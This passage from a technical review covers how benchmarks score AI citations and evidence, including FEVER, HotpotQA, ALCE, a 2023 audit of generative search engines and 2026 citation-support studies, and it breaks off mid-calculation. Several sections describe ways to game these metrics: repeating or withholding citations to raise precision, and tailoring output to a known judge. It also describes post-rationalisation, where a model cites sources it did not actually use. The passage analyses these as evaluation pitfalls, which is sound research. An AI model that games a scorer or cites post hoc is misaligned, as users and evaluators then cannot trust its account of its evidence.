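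Giving the same cases to independent experts would show how often a case has a single right answer. The planned BEACON study, listed in TrialX's *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations*, would give 100 synthetic cases to five models and to two independent boards of specialists for each group of cancers.

Approximate matching is the largest uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues concede that strict scoring may explain some of the unsolved decisions, but argue that the share is small because the oncologists endorsed all nine "incorrect" verdicts in their sample. But most of the unsolved decisions don't depend on "incorrect" verdicts. All nine models received "partial" on 481 of the 845 decisions, and all nine received "incorrect" on only nine. The oncologists disagreed with the scorer only about whether answers were "partial" or "correct".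 One disputed 2.7% of the "partial" verdicts, and the other disputed 9.0%.

A decision leaves the unsolved set if even one of its nine verdicts should have been "correct". If 9.0% of "partial" verdicts are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in nine is 1 − 0.91⁹ = 57%, or about 275 of the 481 decisions. If the errors fall on the same decisions for every model, the chance is 9.0%, or about 43 decisions. With the first oncologist's rate of 2.7%, these counts fall to 105 and 13. The sample wasn't designed to estimate this, so the range shows only that 93.1% agreement on single verdicts leaves the 42.1% figure uncertain. Some decisions may also count as solved when they were not, since one oncologist disputed 15.0% of the scorer's "correct" verdicts.

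Zhang and colleagues give two more arguments that the failures reflect a real limit in the models. First, replies to the unsolved decisions had an average content score of only 0.09 out of 1, which suggests that they were not close to correct. However, the same matching program produced those scores, and it can give a low score to a right answer that is worded differently. Second, failures cluster where the model must choose a pathway before reasoning within it, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that models lack this kind of judgment. They may be right, but these decisions are also scored by a different rule. When the correct answer is to stop, the scorer compares lists of requested information, whereas for routing it compares the wording of the next step. The difference between the two groups therefore reflects both the models and the rules.

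Rescoring the saved replies at several thresholds would show how much the result depends on the thresholds of 0.35 and 0.67. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) scores how well models extract shared and conflicting statements from texts. Raising its matching threshold from 0.60 to 0.90 lowered one model's F1 for shared statements from 61.1 to 56.1, but the overall pattern stayed the same. Changing the thresholds may leave a ranking intact, but it would probably change an absolute figure such as 42.1%.

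Scoring can be repeatable without being valid, so a rerun that again gives 845 unsolved decisions would not confirm the figure. Checking validity requires a judgment made independently of the rules. For example, oncologists could grade the replies to a random sample of those decisions without seeing the scorer's verdict. Zhang and colleagues have released the questions, replies and scorer, so other researchers could run this check.

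## FEVER: cited evidence compared with a reference set

AusClinBench and the oncology benchmark score a model's decision but not the evidence it cites. FEVER, a dataset for checking factual claims against Wikipedia, scores both together, and later fact-checking benchmarks have adapted its rule. FEVER dates from 2018, before today's language models, but its measures apply to any reply that lists evidence by identifier.

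### The right label and one complete set

For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators wrote 185,445 short claims by extracting facts from Wikipedia and often altering them. In a separate step, annotators labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For supported and refuted claims, they also marked the sentences that justified the label. About 17% of claims need more than one sentence as evidence. For example, the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA needs one sentence that locates the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank.

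The marked sentences had to support or refute the claim without outside knowledge. A sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. The correct label under the guidelines is therefore "not enough info".

A claim can have several evidence sets, each enough on its own to support or refute it. For a supported or refuted claim, a system earns credit only if it gives the right label and returns every sentence in at least one set. For a "not enough info" claim, the right label alone earns credit. The FEVER score is the share of claims that earn credit.

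The first system that Thorne and colleagues tested retrieved five Wikipedia pages, selected five sentences from them and passed those to a classifier. It got 50.91% of the labels right, but its FEVER score was 31.87%. A public competition later that year used a new test set, and the best of its 23 teams had a FEVER score of 64.21% (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018, *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*).

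"Not enough info" is exempt from the evidence rule, and a third of the test claims have that label, so a program that always gives it scores 33.33% without reading anything. That score is higher than the 2018 baseline's and would have beaten eight of the 23 teams.

Under FEVER's rule, the ten refund replies score 20%, although 60% of the decisions are correct. Only replies 4 and 9 receive credit. Reply 4 cites both items it needs, and its unnecessary citation of E7 does not lower its score. Reply 9 correctly answers "insufficient", which requires no evidence. Replies 1, 2, 5 and 7 give the right decision, but each omits one needed item. A program that always answered "insufficient" would also score 20%, so an evaluator who uses this rule should report results separately for each possible correct decision.

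### Precision and recall over cited items

The FEVER score treats a reply that omits one item the same as a reply that cites nothing useful. Citation precision and recall give partial credit. When there is a reference evidence set, a citation is right if the cited item belongs to that set:

citation precision = right citations ÷ all citations

citation recall = right citations ÷ items in the reference set

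The table applies both to the refund replies. The nonexistent items E9 and E11 simply count as wrong citations here.

| Case | Cited | Right | Needed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | – |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
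| 8 (unreadable) | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 0.00 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | 14 | 8 | 16 | | |

Pooling adds up the counts across cases before calculating the rates, which gives a precision of 8/14 = 57.1%, a recall of 8/16 = 50.0% and an F1 of 53.3%. Averaging calculates a rate for each case and then takes the mean, which gives a precision of 58.3% over the eight replies with citations. Average recall is 45.8% over the eight cases with reference evidence, counting the parse failure as zero.

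Pooling gives more weight to replies with many citations, so a few cases where a model lists dozens of items can determine its score. Averaging gives each case equal weight, which suits a question about the typical decision. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) averages over questions. Its dataset has about 113,000 questions, most of which require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles, and annotators marked the sentences needed to answer them.

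Average F1 can be calculated in two ways. Yang and colleagues calculate F1 for each question and then take the mean. For the eight refund cases with reference evidence, this gives 49.2%, while calculating F1 from the average precision and recall gives 51.3%.

**Duplicates.** Suppose a reply cites E4 three times and E7 once, and only E4 is in the reference set. Precision is 3/4 if the program counts every entry and 1/2 if it removes duplicates first. A public copy of FEVER's scoring program, *scorer.py*, counts every entry, while a copy of HotpotQA's, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, removes duplicates. Removing them is safer, because otherwise a model can raise its precision by repeating a citation that is likely to be right.

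**Empty lists.** A reply without citations has a precision of 0/0, so the program needs a rule. The copy of FEVER's program gives it 1, because it contains no wrong citations, and HotpotQA's gives it 0. If case 8 were scored as an empty list, mean precision over the eight cases with reference evidence would be 70.8% under the first rule and 58.3% under the second. Under the first rule, a model can raise its precision by citing nothing when it is unsure.

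The reference set can also be empty, as in cases 6 and 9. Pooled precision counts both citations in case 6 as wrong, because nothing in that packet settles the case. FEVER's program leaves out all "not enough info" claims when it calculates precision and recall. Leaving out cases 6 and 9 in the same way would raise pooled precision to 8/12, or 66.7%. HotpotQA's program would give case 9 an exact-match score of 1 but an F1 of zero. The zero F1 doesn't arise in HotpotQA for a correct answer, because every question has supporting sentences, but an evaluation that reused the code would penalise a correct empty list.

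Hugging Face's *FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) metric* merges all of a claim's alternative evidence sets into one to compute recall. In its example, the sets are {E1, E2} and {E3, E4}, and the system cites E1 and E2. The FEVER score is 1 because the first set is complete, but recall is 0.5 because two of the four merged items are missing. A model should not lose recall for omitting evidence it did not need.

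Comparing the reply with the set it matches best would give a recall of 1. But if the model cited all four items, comparing them with one set would give a precision of 0.5, although every citation is valid. Using the best-matching set for recall and the merged set for precision solves this. FEVER's own program works roughly this way, except that recall is 1 if the reply cites a complete set and 0 otherwise.

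The Hugging Face version also gives FEVER credit only after it finds a complete evidence set, so a correct "not enough info" label gets no credit if the key contains no sets. The refund replies would then score 10% instead of 20%. An evaluator can avoid this by entering one empty set in the key, since every reply contains all the items of an empty set.

The table shows how much these choices matter for the same ten replies.

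| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled over citations | 57.1% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Averaged over cases | 58.3% | 45.8% | 51.3% |
| FEVER's program, with case 8 as an empty list | 70.8% | 12.5% | 21.3% |

Most of the drop in F1 comes from FEVER's rule for recall, because only reply 4 cites a complete evidence set. Citation F1 scores from two evaluations can therefore be compared only if both use the same rules.

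### Joint scores in HotpotQA

HotpotQA gives partial credit for both the answer and the evidence. Its answers are short phrases, so precision and recall for the answer compare words. Yang and colleagues combine them with the evidence scores for each question:

joint precision = answer precision × evidence precision

joint recall = answer recall × evidence recall

Joint F1 is the harmonic mean of these two. On questions that came with ten paragraphs, the 2018 baseline had an F1 of 59.0% for answers and 66.6% for evidence, but a joint F1 of only 41.4%. People reached a joint F1 of 82.6%, yet both their answer and their sentences matched another annotator's exactly on only 52.3% of questions. Requiring an exact match of evidence sets would therefore penalise even careful people. For the refund replies, joint F1 equals the evidence F1 when the decision is right and zero when it is wrong. The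 average over the eight cases with reference evidence falls from 49.2% for evidence F1 to 42.9% for joint F1, because reply 3 cites one right item for a wrong decision.

*Compiled Memory* (2026) also reports a "joint F1" on HotpotQA but defines it as answer F1 multiplied by evidence F1. If the answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and the evidence has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, Yang and colleagues' formula gives 0.50 and the product gives 0.44. The study used the measure to test revised instructions for GPT-4o. An early version raised answer F1 but lowered evidence F1, a difference that a joint score alone would not have shown. This happened because the process that produced the instructions had covered only how to reach the answer.

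### Separating better answers from better evidence

Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, measure how much of a gain in a joint score comes from the answers and how much from the evidence. They save the answers and evidence from two versions of a system and score all four combinations, including old answers with new evidence and new answers with old evidence. This requires no further model calls.

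Suppose a revised prompt improves the refund replies. The model now cites all the needed evidence in cases 1, 2, 3 and 4, and also gets case 3 right. Everything else stays the same. Under FEVER's rule the score rises from 20% to 50%:

| | Old evidence | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Old decisions | 20% | 40% |
| New decisions | 20% | 50% |

Replacing the evidence first adds 20 points, and then replacing the decisions adds 10. Replacing the decisions first adds nothing, and then replacing the evidence adds 30. The 10-point difference comes from case 3, which earns credit only when both its decision and its evidence are right. Neither order is more correct, so Chen and Li report both.

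Their first study used 7,890 claims from FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that includes tables and requires evidence even for claims labelled "not enough info". They compared the evidence found by two existing systems, DCUF and UnifEE. Four trained versions of the language model DeBERTa labelled the claims. The scores below are percentages averaged over the four versions.

| Answers based on | Scored with DCUF evidence | Scored with UnifEE evidence |
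|---|---|---|
| DCUF evidence | 32.41 | 40.33 |
| UnifEE evidence | 32.94 | 42.02 |

Switching from DCUF to UnifEE raised the joint score by 9.61 points but answer accuracy by only 1.96. Changing only the evidence passed to the scorer raised the joint score by 7.92 points with the old answers and 9.08 with the new ones. At least four-fifths of the gain therefore required no change in any answer. The split may differ for other classifiers. All four classifiers had trained on DCUF evidence, which may have limited how much they gained from UnifEE's. They also never answered "not enough info", so the 501 claims with that label scored zero in every combination of answers and evidence.

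The second study tested two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on FEVER, FEVEROUS and SciFact, a set of scientific claims. Chen and Li ranked the same candidate evidence with two methods, BM25 and BGE. They also varied the answer format and the amount of evidence (256 or 2,048 tokens), and collected 470,400 replies. They measured how much BGE's evidence raised the score when the answers based on BM25's evidence stayed fixed.

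On FEVEROUS, this gain was 3.84 points larger for Qwen and 3.10 points larger for Llama with 2,048 tokens than with 256. Before the main runs, Chen and Li had decided to call such an effect replicated only if it reached two points for both models on at least two datasets, including SciFact, and it did not meet that criterion. The same token limit also covered different shares of the evidence on each dataset, since 256 tokens held about 5% of the candidate evidence on FEVEROUS and 65% on SciFact. Most effects of the answer format were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

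The gain from evidence can grow even when the system performs worse overall. With more text in Qwen's input on FEVER, the gain from BGE's evidence grew by 1.17 points, but the joint score with BGE fell by 1.83 points.

Average accuracy and the share of complete evidence sets cannot replace this comparison. If half the answers are right and half the evidence sets are complete, the joint score can be anywhere from 0 to 50%, depending on how many cases have both. Multiplying the averages for Qwen on FEVER gives an estimate that extra text increases the evidence gain by 0.11 points, but the actual increase is 1.17 points. Evaluators therefore need to save the answer and evidence for every case.

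In both studies, a search program selected the evidence and the model supplied only the label. Unlike the evidence cited in the refund replies, the submitted evidence was therefore not the model's own account of what it relied on.

### Valid evidence that annotators missed

A citation outside the reference set may still be good evidence, so precision measured against that set can be too low. To measure how much FEVER's annotators missed, Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search all of Wikipedia for usable sentences for 1% of the data, with no suggested time limit. The regular annotators had found 72.36% of these sentences. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", the expert added 34 sentences, most of them from lists of his films. The sentences the regular annotators marked were usually right, with a precision of 95.42% against the experts' choices.

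These omissions affected the scores. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 cases in which the baseline had a wrong label or lacked the required evidence. In 21.85% of them, the baseline had found valid evidence that the annotators had not marked. After the competition, volunteers reviewed evidence submitted for 618 claims and found 308 new evidence sets. The new evidence supported or refuted 87 claims that had been labelled "not enough info". The organisers had favoured claims that many systems got wrong when selecting claims for this review, so missing evidence and wrong labels are probably more common among them than in the dataset as a whole.

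Thorne and colleagues accept that the annotations are incomplete but argue they are useful during development, and recommend having people check the apparently wrong citations later. The missing annotations could change the ranking of systems if some lose a larger share of credit than others. FEVER's annotation tool displayed the page on the claim's main subject and the pages linked from it, so a system that searches elsewhere is probably more likely to return valid sentences that nobody marked.

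A small evidence packet makes this problem easier to solve. The ten refund cases contain only 80 items, so two people could judge every one, which isn't feasible for all of Wikipedia. Each judgment also has a larger effect on the score. If the annotators decided that E7 was valid evidence in case 4, pooled precision would rise from 57.1% to 64.3%.

### Citing everything to raise recall

FEVER's rule does not penalise extra citations, so a system can improve its chance of including a complete set by citing more. The competition limited this by reading only the first five sentences. Even so, teams with low precision did well:

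| Team | Place | Precision | Recall | Evidence F1 | Correct labels | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC-NLP | 1 | 42.27 | 70.91 | 52.96 | 68.21 | 64.21 |
| UCL Machine Reading Group | 2 | 22.16 | 82.84 | 34.97 | 67.62 | 62.52 |
| Papelo | 4 | 92.18 | 50.02 | 64.85 | 61.08 | 57.36 |

Papelo had the highest evidence F1 of any team but finished fourth. UCL finished second even though nearly four in five of its citations were wrong. UCL also labelled more claims correctly than Papelo, so evidence alone does not explain the difference in their FEVER scores.

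A limit of five is strict when a system searches all of Wikipedia, but loose for a packet of eight items. Suppose all nine readable refund replies kept their decisions but cited E1 to E8 in order. Pooled recall would rise from 50.0% to 93.8%, while precision would fall from 57.1% to 20.8%. Without a limit, the FEVER score would triple to 60%, the same as accuracy. With a limit of five, the program would read only E1 to E5, which include all the needed evidence in cases 2, 5 and 7. Together with case 9, these would bring the score to 40%, twice the original, even though the replies made no attempt to select evidence. Evaluators using small packets should therefore report precision beside the FEVER score or set a much lower limit.

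### Cited evidence that the model did not use

A model can cite exactly the right items without having used them. Chen and Li point to earlier research that found clues to the correct labels in the wording of FEVER's claims, so a model may label some claims correctly without any evidence and could then look for sentences that fit the label.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, but faithful only if the model also received the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document that agrees. The citation is correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The reply would look identical if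 the model had used the document, so no comparison with a reference set can detect post-rationalisation.

They tested for it with Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from supplied documents:

1. The model answered a question from five documents and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document.
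3. The model answered again, and the researchers checked whether it now cited the altered document for that phrase.

The phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those answers, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it before, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else.

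Wallat and colleagues summarise this as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations", but the figure applies only to planted phrases in one of the three conditions, not to the model's ordinary citations. The two higher rates may also reflect errors in judging evidence, and not necessarily that the answer came first, because the altered documents were already relevant to the question and the model may have mistaken the added phrase for real support. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text does not change how the model forms its answer. They tested one model, which wrote an answer without citations before writing the cited version, and call for tests on more models.

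Removing evidence tests reliance more directly. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) does this with HotpotQA, removing either the sentences a model marked as relevant or those it marked as irrelevant. If the answer depends on the sentences marked relevant, removing them should change it more often than removing the others. The audit of cryptocurrency monitoring described earlier instead tested reliance by keeping the evidence and changing the risk score beside it.

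For refund case 4, the evaluator could run the model repeatedly on three versions of the packet: the full one, one without the cited items E2 and E6, and one without two uncited items, such as E1 and E3. If the decision usually changes from "approve" to "insufficient" only when E2 and E6 are missing, the model probably relied on them. If the decision stays the same without them, the result is harder to interpret, because the remaining items may support the same decision.

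The refund schema puts "decision" before "evidence", so the model chooses its citations after writing the decision. Putting "evidence" first would reverse the order, but the model could still choose items to fit a decision already reached in hidden reasoning.

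## ALCE and the audit of search engines: citations judged by support

FEVER's scorer relies on evidence that annotators mark as correct before any system runs, which isn't feasible when a system can cite any page on the web. Evaluators can instead read the cited pages and judge whether they support what the system wrote. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statements, and citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support.

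Recall in this sense covers only what the reply contains, so a reply that omits the decisive evidence can still score 100%. If a model gives written reasons for a decision, the two measures show whether the sources it cites support those reasons, but not whether it overlooked a source that would have changed the decision.

### The 2023 audit

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) tested four services that answered questions in prose with links to web pages: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. In February and March 2023, they gave each service 1,450 queries, including past Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam.

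The 34 annotators treated each sentence as one statement and skipped only those that made no claim about the outside world, such as "Would you like to learn more?" For every other sentence, they judged whether the cited pages together fully supported it. A sentence counted as fully supported if an ordinary reader would agree that it was true "according to" those pages. They then graded each citation separately as giving full, partial or no support.

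citation recall = fully supported statements ÷ all statements about the outside world

citation precision = (F + P) ÷ N

F is the number of citations that fully support their statement on their own. P is the number of partly supporting citations that earn credit. They earn it only if the cited pages together fully support the statement and no single page does. N is the total number of citations. For example, a sentence may claim that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cite one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but both citations count toward P because the pages together do.

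| Engine | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% |

YouChat accounts for much of the low average recall; the other three engines average 65.0%. NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the queries, while the others answered nearly all. These figures describe products from early 2023, but the definitions are still useful.

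An answer with good citations was not necessarily useful. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited, so its citations were accurate but its answer did not address the question. Across the four engines, those with higher citation precision received lower usefulness ratings (a correlation of −0.96), though four engines are too few to show a general rule.

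### How ALCE automates the judgment

Each answer with citations took an annotator about four minutes. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, replaced the annotators with a program in a benchmark called ALCE. It has 3,000 questions, and models answer them from passages of 100 words, citing up to three passages per statement. The program works as follows:

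1. It splits the reply into sentences and treats each one as a statement.
2. It joins the text of all the passages that the statement cites.
3. It gives the joined text and the statement to an entailment model, which decides whether the first text supports the second. The statement's recall is 1 if the answer is yes, and 0 if the answer is no or there are no citations.
4. If recall is 0, every citation for that statement gets a precision of 0.
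5. If recall is 1, the program tests each citation twice. It checks whether the passage supports the statement alone, and whether the other passages still support it without that passage. A citation scores 0 if it fails alone and the others succeed without it. Otherwise it scores 1.
6. It averages recall over statements and precision over citations.

The entailment model is a language model with 11 billion parameters, so ALCE depends on a model judge even though the rules around it are fixed.

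### One sentence with three citations

In refund case 4, the model approved the refund and cited E2, E6 and E7. Suppose it also wrote a reason: "The customer bought the kettle on 3 May and returned it unused on 20 May." E2, the receipt, shows the purchase date. E6, the returns form, shows the return date and that the kettle was unused. E7, an undated warehouse note, also records that the kettle was unused.

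| Passages given to the entailment model | Do they support the sentence? |
|---|---|
| E2, E6 and E7 | yes |
| E2 alone | no |
| E6 alone | no |
| E7 alone | no |
| E6 and E7, without E2 | no |
| E2 and E7, without E6 | no |
| E2 and E6, without E7 | yes |

Recall is 1 under both methods. Under ALCE, precision is 2/3. E2 and E6 count because removing either one leaves the sentence unsupported. E7 doesn't count because it doesn't support the sentence alone, and E2 and E6 are enough without it. Under the formula from the 2023 audit, precision is 3/3 because each citation partly supports the sentence, none fully supports it alone, and all three together do.

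If the support judgments are consistent, the two rules can differ only when no single citation supports the whole statement and one citation repeats part of what the others contain. When at least one citation supports the whole statement by itself, both rules give credit only to citations that do so.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on where a statement ends. *ALiiCE* (2024) splits a sentence into smaller claims and matches each claim with the citations attached to it. Suppose the model puts E2 after the purchase date, and E6 and E7 after the rest. E2 then fully supports the first claim and E6 fully supports the second, so E7 gets no credit under either rule and both rules give 2/3. This works only if the model places its citations beside the relevant claims, and *ALiiCE* found that most of the models it tested rarely placed citations inside sentences.

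### The penalty for thorough citing

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, object that ALCE penalises replies that cite two sources for the same fact. Suppose E7 is instead a courier's record with the same date and condition as the returns form. E6 and E7 each make the other unnecessary, so ALCE gives neither any credit and precision is 1/3. Without E7, precision would have been 2/2.

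Qian and colleagues credit a citation if it supports the statement on its own, or if a group of other cited passages supports the statement only when combined with it. The table applies all three rules to different versions of E7.

| What E7 contains | 2023 audit | ALCE | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition only | 3/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Return date and condition, like E6 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
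| Both dates and the condition | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |

In the last row, E7 supports the sentence by itself. Qian and colleagues still credit E2 and E6 because those two together would also support it. No two rules give the same result in all three rows.

The choice of rule can change a ranking. Among seven models tested on the question set ASQA, GPT-3.5-turbo ranked fifth under ALCE's rule, with a precision of 51.9%, and first under the new one, with 67.6%. But another result in the same study casts doubt on the calculation. On the question set WebGLM-QA, the precision of a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B fell from 79.8% under ALCE's rule to 75.9% under the new one. Under the definitions, precision can't fall, because any citation that passes ALCE's test also passes the new one. The printed formula also omits the condition that the group must fail without the citation, so the program may not have matched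 the definition in the text.

Gao and colleagues meant to allow more citations than the minimum needed, noting that writers often cite extra sources to add credibility and that readers may want them for medical advice. ALCE accepts extra sources that each support the whole statement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it wrongly penalises some that support only part of the statement. This happens because they found no model that could reliably detect partial support.

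Qian and colleagues report both scores because some uses need short citation lists and others need thorough ones. Measuring support and redundancy separately is clearer. *DeepTRACE* (2025) does this by calculating the share of listed sources that a reply needs to support its relevant statements. An evaluator can then tell whether a model cited irrelevant pages or more good ones than necessary.

Recent evaluations still use different definitions. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) uses ALCE's definitions of citation precision and recall. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) accepts a citation if it supports some key points of the statement, so it would probably give 3/3 in every row of the table above.

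### Agreement with people

To test the program, Gao and colleagues had people judge replies from three systems. The table gives the results on ASQA, where one system generated four replies and kept the one with the highest ALCE recall.

| System | Recall, people | Recall, ALCE | Precision, people | Precision, ALCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 74.7% | 75.3% | 76.6% | 74.4% |
| ChatGPT, best of four | 79.3% | 83.9% | 81.9% | 80.8% |
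| Vicuna-13B | 51.6% | 50.3% | 51.5% | 50.1% |

ALCE's average scores are close to those of the human raters, and both rank the systems in the same order. They agree less on individual judgments, where ALCE matched the raters on 85.1% for recall (kappa 0.698) and 77.6% for precision (kappa 0.525). The raters accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE marked as irrelevant. These errors partly cancel out in an average, so ALCE is better at comparing systems than at checking a particular citation.

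Some of the disagreement over precision comes from different definitions rather than errors by the entailment model. The raters accepted any citation that gave at least partial support, as long as the cited passages together fully supported the sentence. They would have accepted E7 as a warehouse note, but ALCE would reject it even if the entailment model made no mistakes.

The second row of the table gives results for a system that uses the measure to choose its replies. Picking the highest-scoring of four replies raised recall by 8.6 points as measured by ALCE, but by only 4.6 points as judged by people. This selection favours replies with better citations, but also replies that the entailment model overrates. On the question set ELI5, the two gains were closer, at 10.2 and 8.9 points.

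### Writing for the judge

Copying text from a source is the easiest way to get a high support score. Gao and colleagues tested a program that returned the first two sentences of the top search result and cited it. Its citation precision and recall were both 98.7%, but it gave 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. ALCE therefore reports correctness as well as citation quality.

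A 2026 competition shows how far a team can tailor its citations to a known judge. In one task of CheckThat!, a yearly contest in automated fact-checking, a system receives a claim, a verdict and a set of evidence pages, and must write an article with citations. The overall score averages four measures: citation precision, citation recall, coverage of the evidence pages, and similarity in content to an article by a human fact-checker. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with one billion parameters, judged citation support by answering yes or no.

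Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, describe the entry that came second of 11. Instead of having a language model write the article, the team used a program that copied one sentence from each evidence page, put "According to" and the website's name in front, and cited the page. Before submitting, the team ran the same judge, with the same prompt, on each citation. If the judge rejected a citation, the program tried the next sentence on the page. On practice data, this check raised precision and recall by 3.1 percentage points.

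| Team | Precision | Recall | Coverage | Match with human article | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider (1st) | 67.1% | 67.1% | 56.3% | 27.8% | 54.6% |
| UTS (2nd) | 29.9% | 29.9% | 99.6% | 34.1% | 48.4% |
| SourceMinds (8th) | 33.7% | 33.9% | 39.4% | 24.5% | 32.9% |

Precision and recall are equal for UTS because each of its cited sentences had exactly one source. The same yes-or-no judgment therefore determined both whether the sentence was supported and whether the citation was good. Uncited sentences did not make the two figures differ, because the competition calculated recall only over sentences with citations. For such an entry, the average of four measures counts the same result twice.

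A high coverage score was also easy to get. The organisers planned to measure the share of evidence that an article cited correctly (*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, 2026), but the scorer that Galat and Rizoiu describe credited every evidence page that the article cited at all. UTS therefore scored 99.6% for coverage, although the judge accepted fewer than a third of its citations.

In the team's other experiments, sentences more relevant to the claim did worse because the judge rejected them more often. Adding the name of the fact-checking organisation lowered precision and recall by 3.7 points because the evidence page did not mention it. Articles by larger language models scored lower overall than the template. Galat and Rizoiu acknowledge that their method does not produce the fluent prose that fact-checking needs.

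Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026*, used an entailment model to edit the citations after a language model had written the article. Their program removed a source if the remaining ones still supported the sentence, much like ALCE's redundancy test. It also searched for sources to add to sentences that had none.

### Repeatable but not right

Galat and Rizoiu recorded the exact version of the judge with a digital fingerprint. They found that using a newer copy could change the overall score by 0.5 to 1 point and using different hardware could change it by 1 to 2 points, though the ranking of systems stayed the same. With the version, prompt, settings and hardware fixed, the same article gets the same score each time.

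Using the same version of the judge each time makes the score repeatable but not necessarily correct, because the judge will repeat any mistakes. The UTS program copied each sentence from the page it cited, so nearly every page should have supported its sentence. Yet even without the "According to" phrase, the scorer accepted only 33.5% of the copied sentences. The full system scored 38.9% during the competition and 29.9% after the organisers corrected the program that finds citations in the text. Faults in that program and stray fragments of web pages may explain some of the rejections, but the judge may also be rejecting exact copies.

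Organisers could discourage teams from tailoring their entries to one judge by rescoring the final entries with a second judge that the teams could not query.

### Support rates in 2026

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC tested 14 models that search the web and write reports with citations, using 130 research questions from two existing benchmarks. For each citation, a program checked whether the link worked, and a model judge decided whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. The table shows six of the models. "Reports" is the share of questions for which the model produced valid citations.

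| Model | Reports | Link works | Relevant page | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the sentence that cites it. For GPT-5.4, only one of 2,159 link checks failed, but fewer than half of the citations supported the facts.

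These support rates are not comparable with the 74.5% precision of the 2023 engines. Onweller and colleagues judge each pair of sentence and source separately, without considering whether several sources together support the sentence. In the first version of refund case 4, no single item supports the whole sentence, so the score would probably be 0/3 under their method, compared with 3/3 under the audit's rule. Their program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it, which may include sentences the source was not meant to support.

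Onweller and colleagues also varied how many searches and other tool calls two models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the support rate fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the fall to information overload. The scoring rule requires each cited page to support the whole sentence alone, so it may also contribute to the fall if the models cite more pages per sentence when they search more.

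In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) give more detail on how often their judge was wrong. In September 2026 they sent 3,611 health questions to Google and collected the AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above the search results. A fixed classifier with eight billion parameters checked 12,175 statements against the pages they cited and found support for 47.1%.

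People then checked 100 statements and agreed with the classifier on 81 (kappa 0.61). In 16 of the 19 disagreements, people found support and the classifier did not. The other two counts below are reconstructed from the published kappa and corrected support rate.

| | People: supported | People: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: supported | 51 | 3 |
| Classifier: not supported | 16 | 30 |

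The classifier accepted 51 of the 67 supported statements (76.1%) and 3 of the 33 unsupported ones (9.1%). If x is the true share of supported statements, the classifier's overall rate should be:

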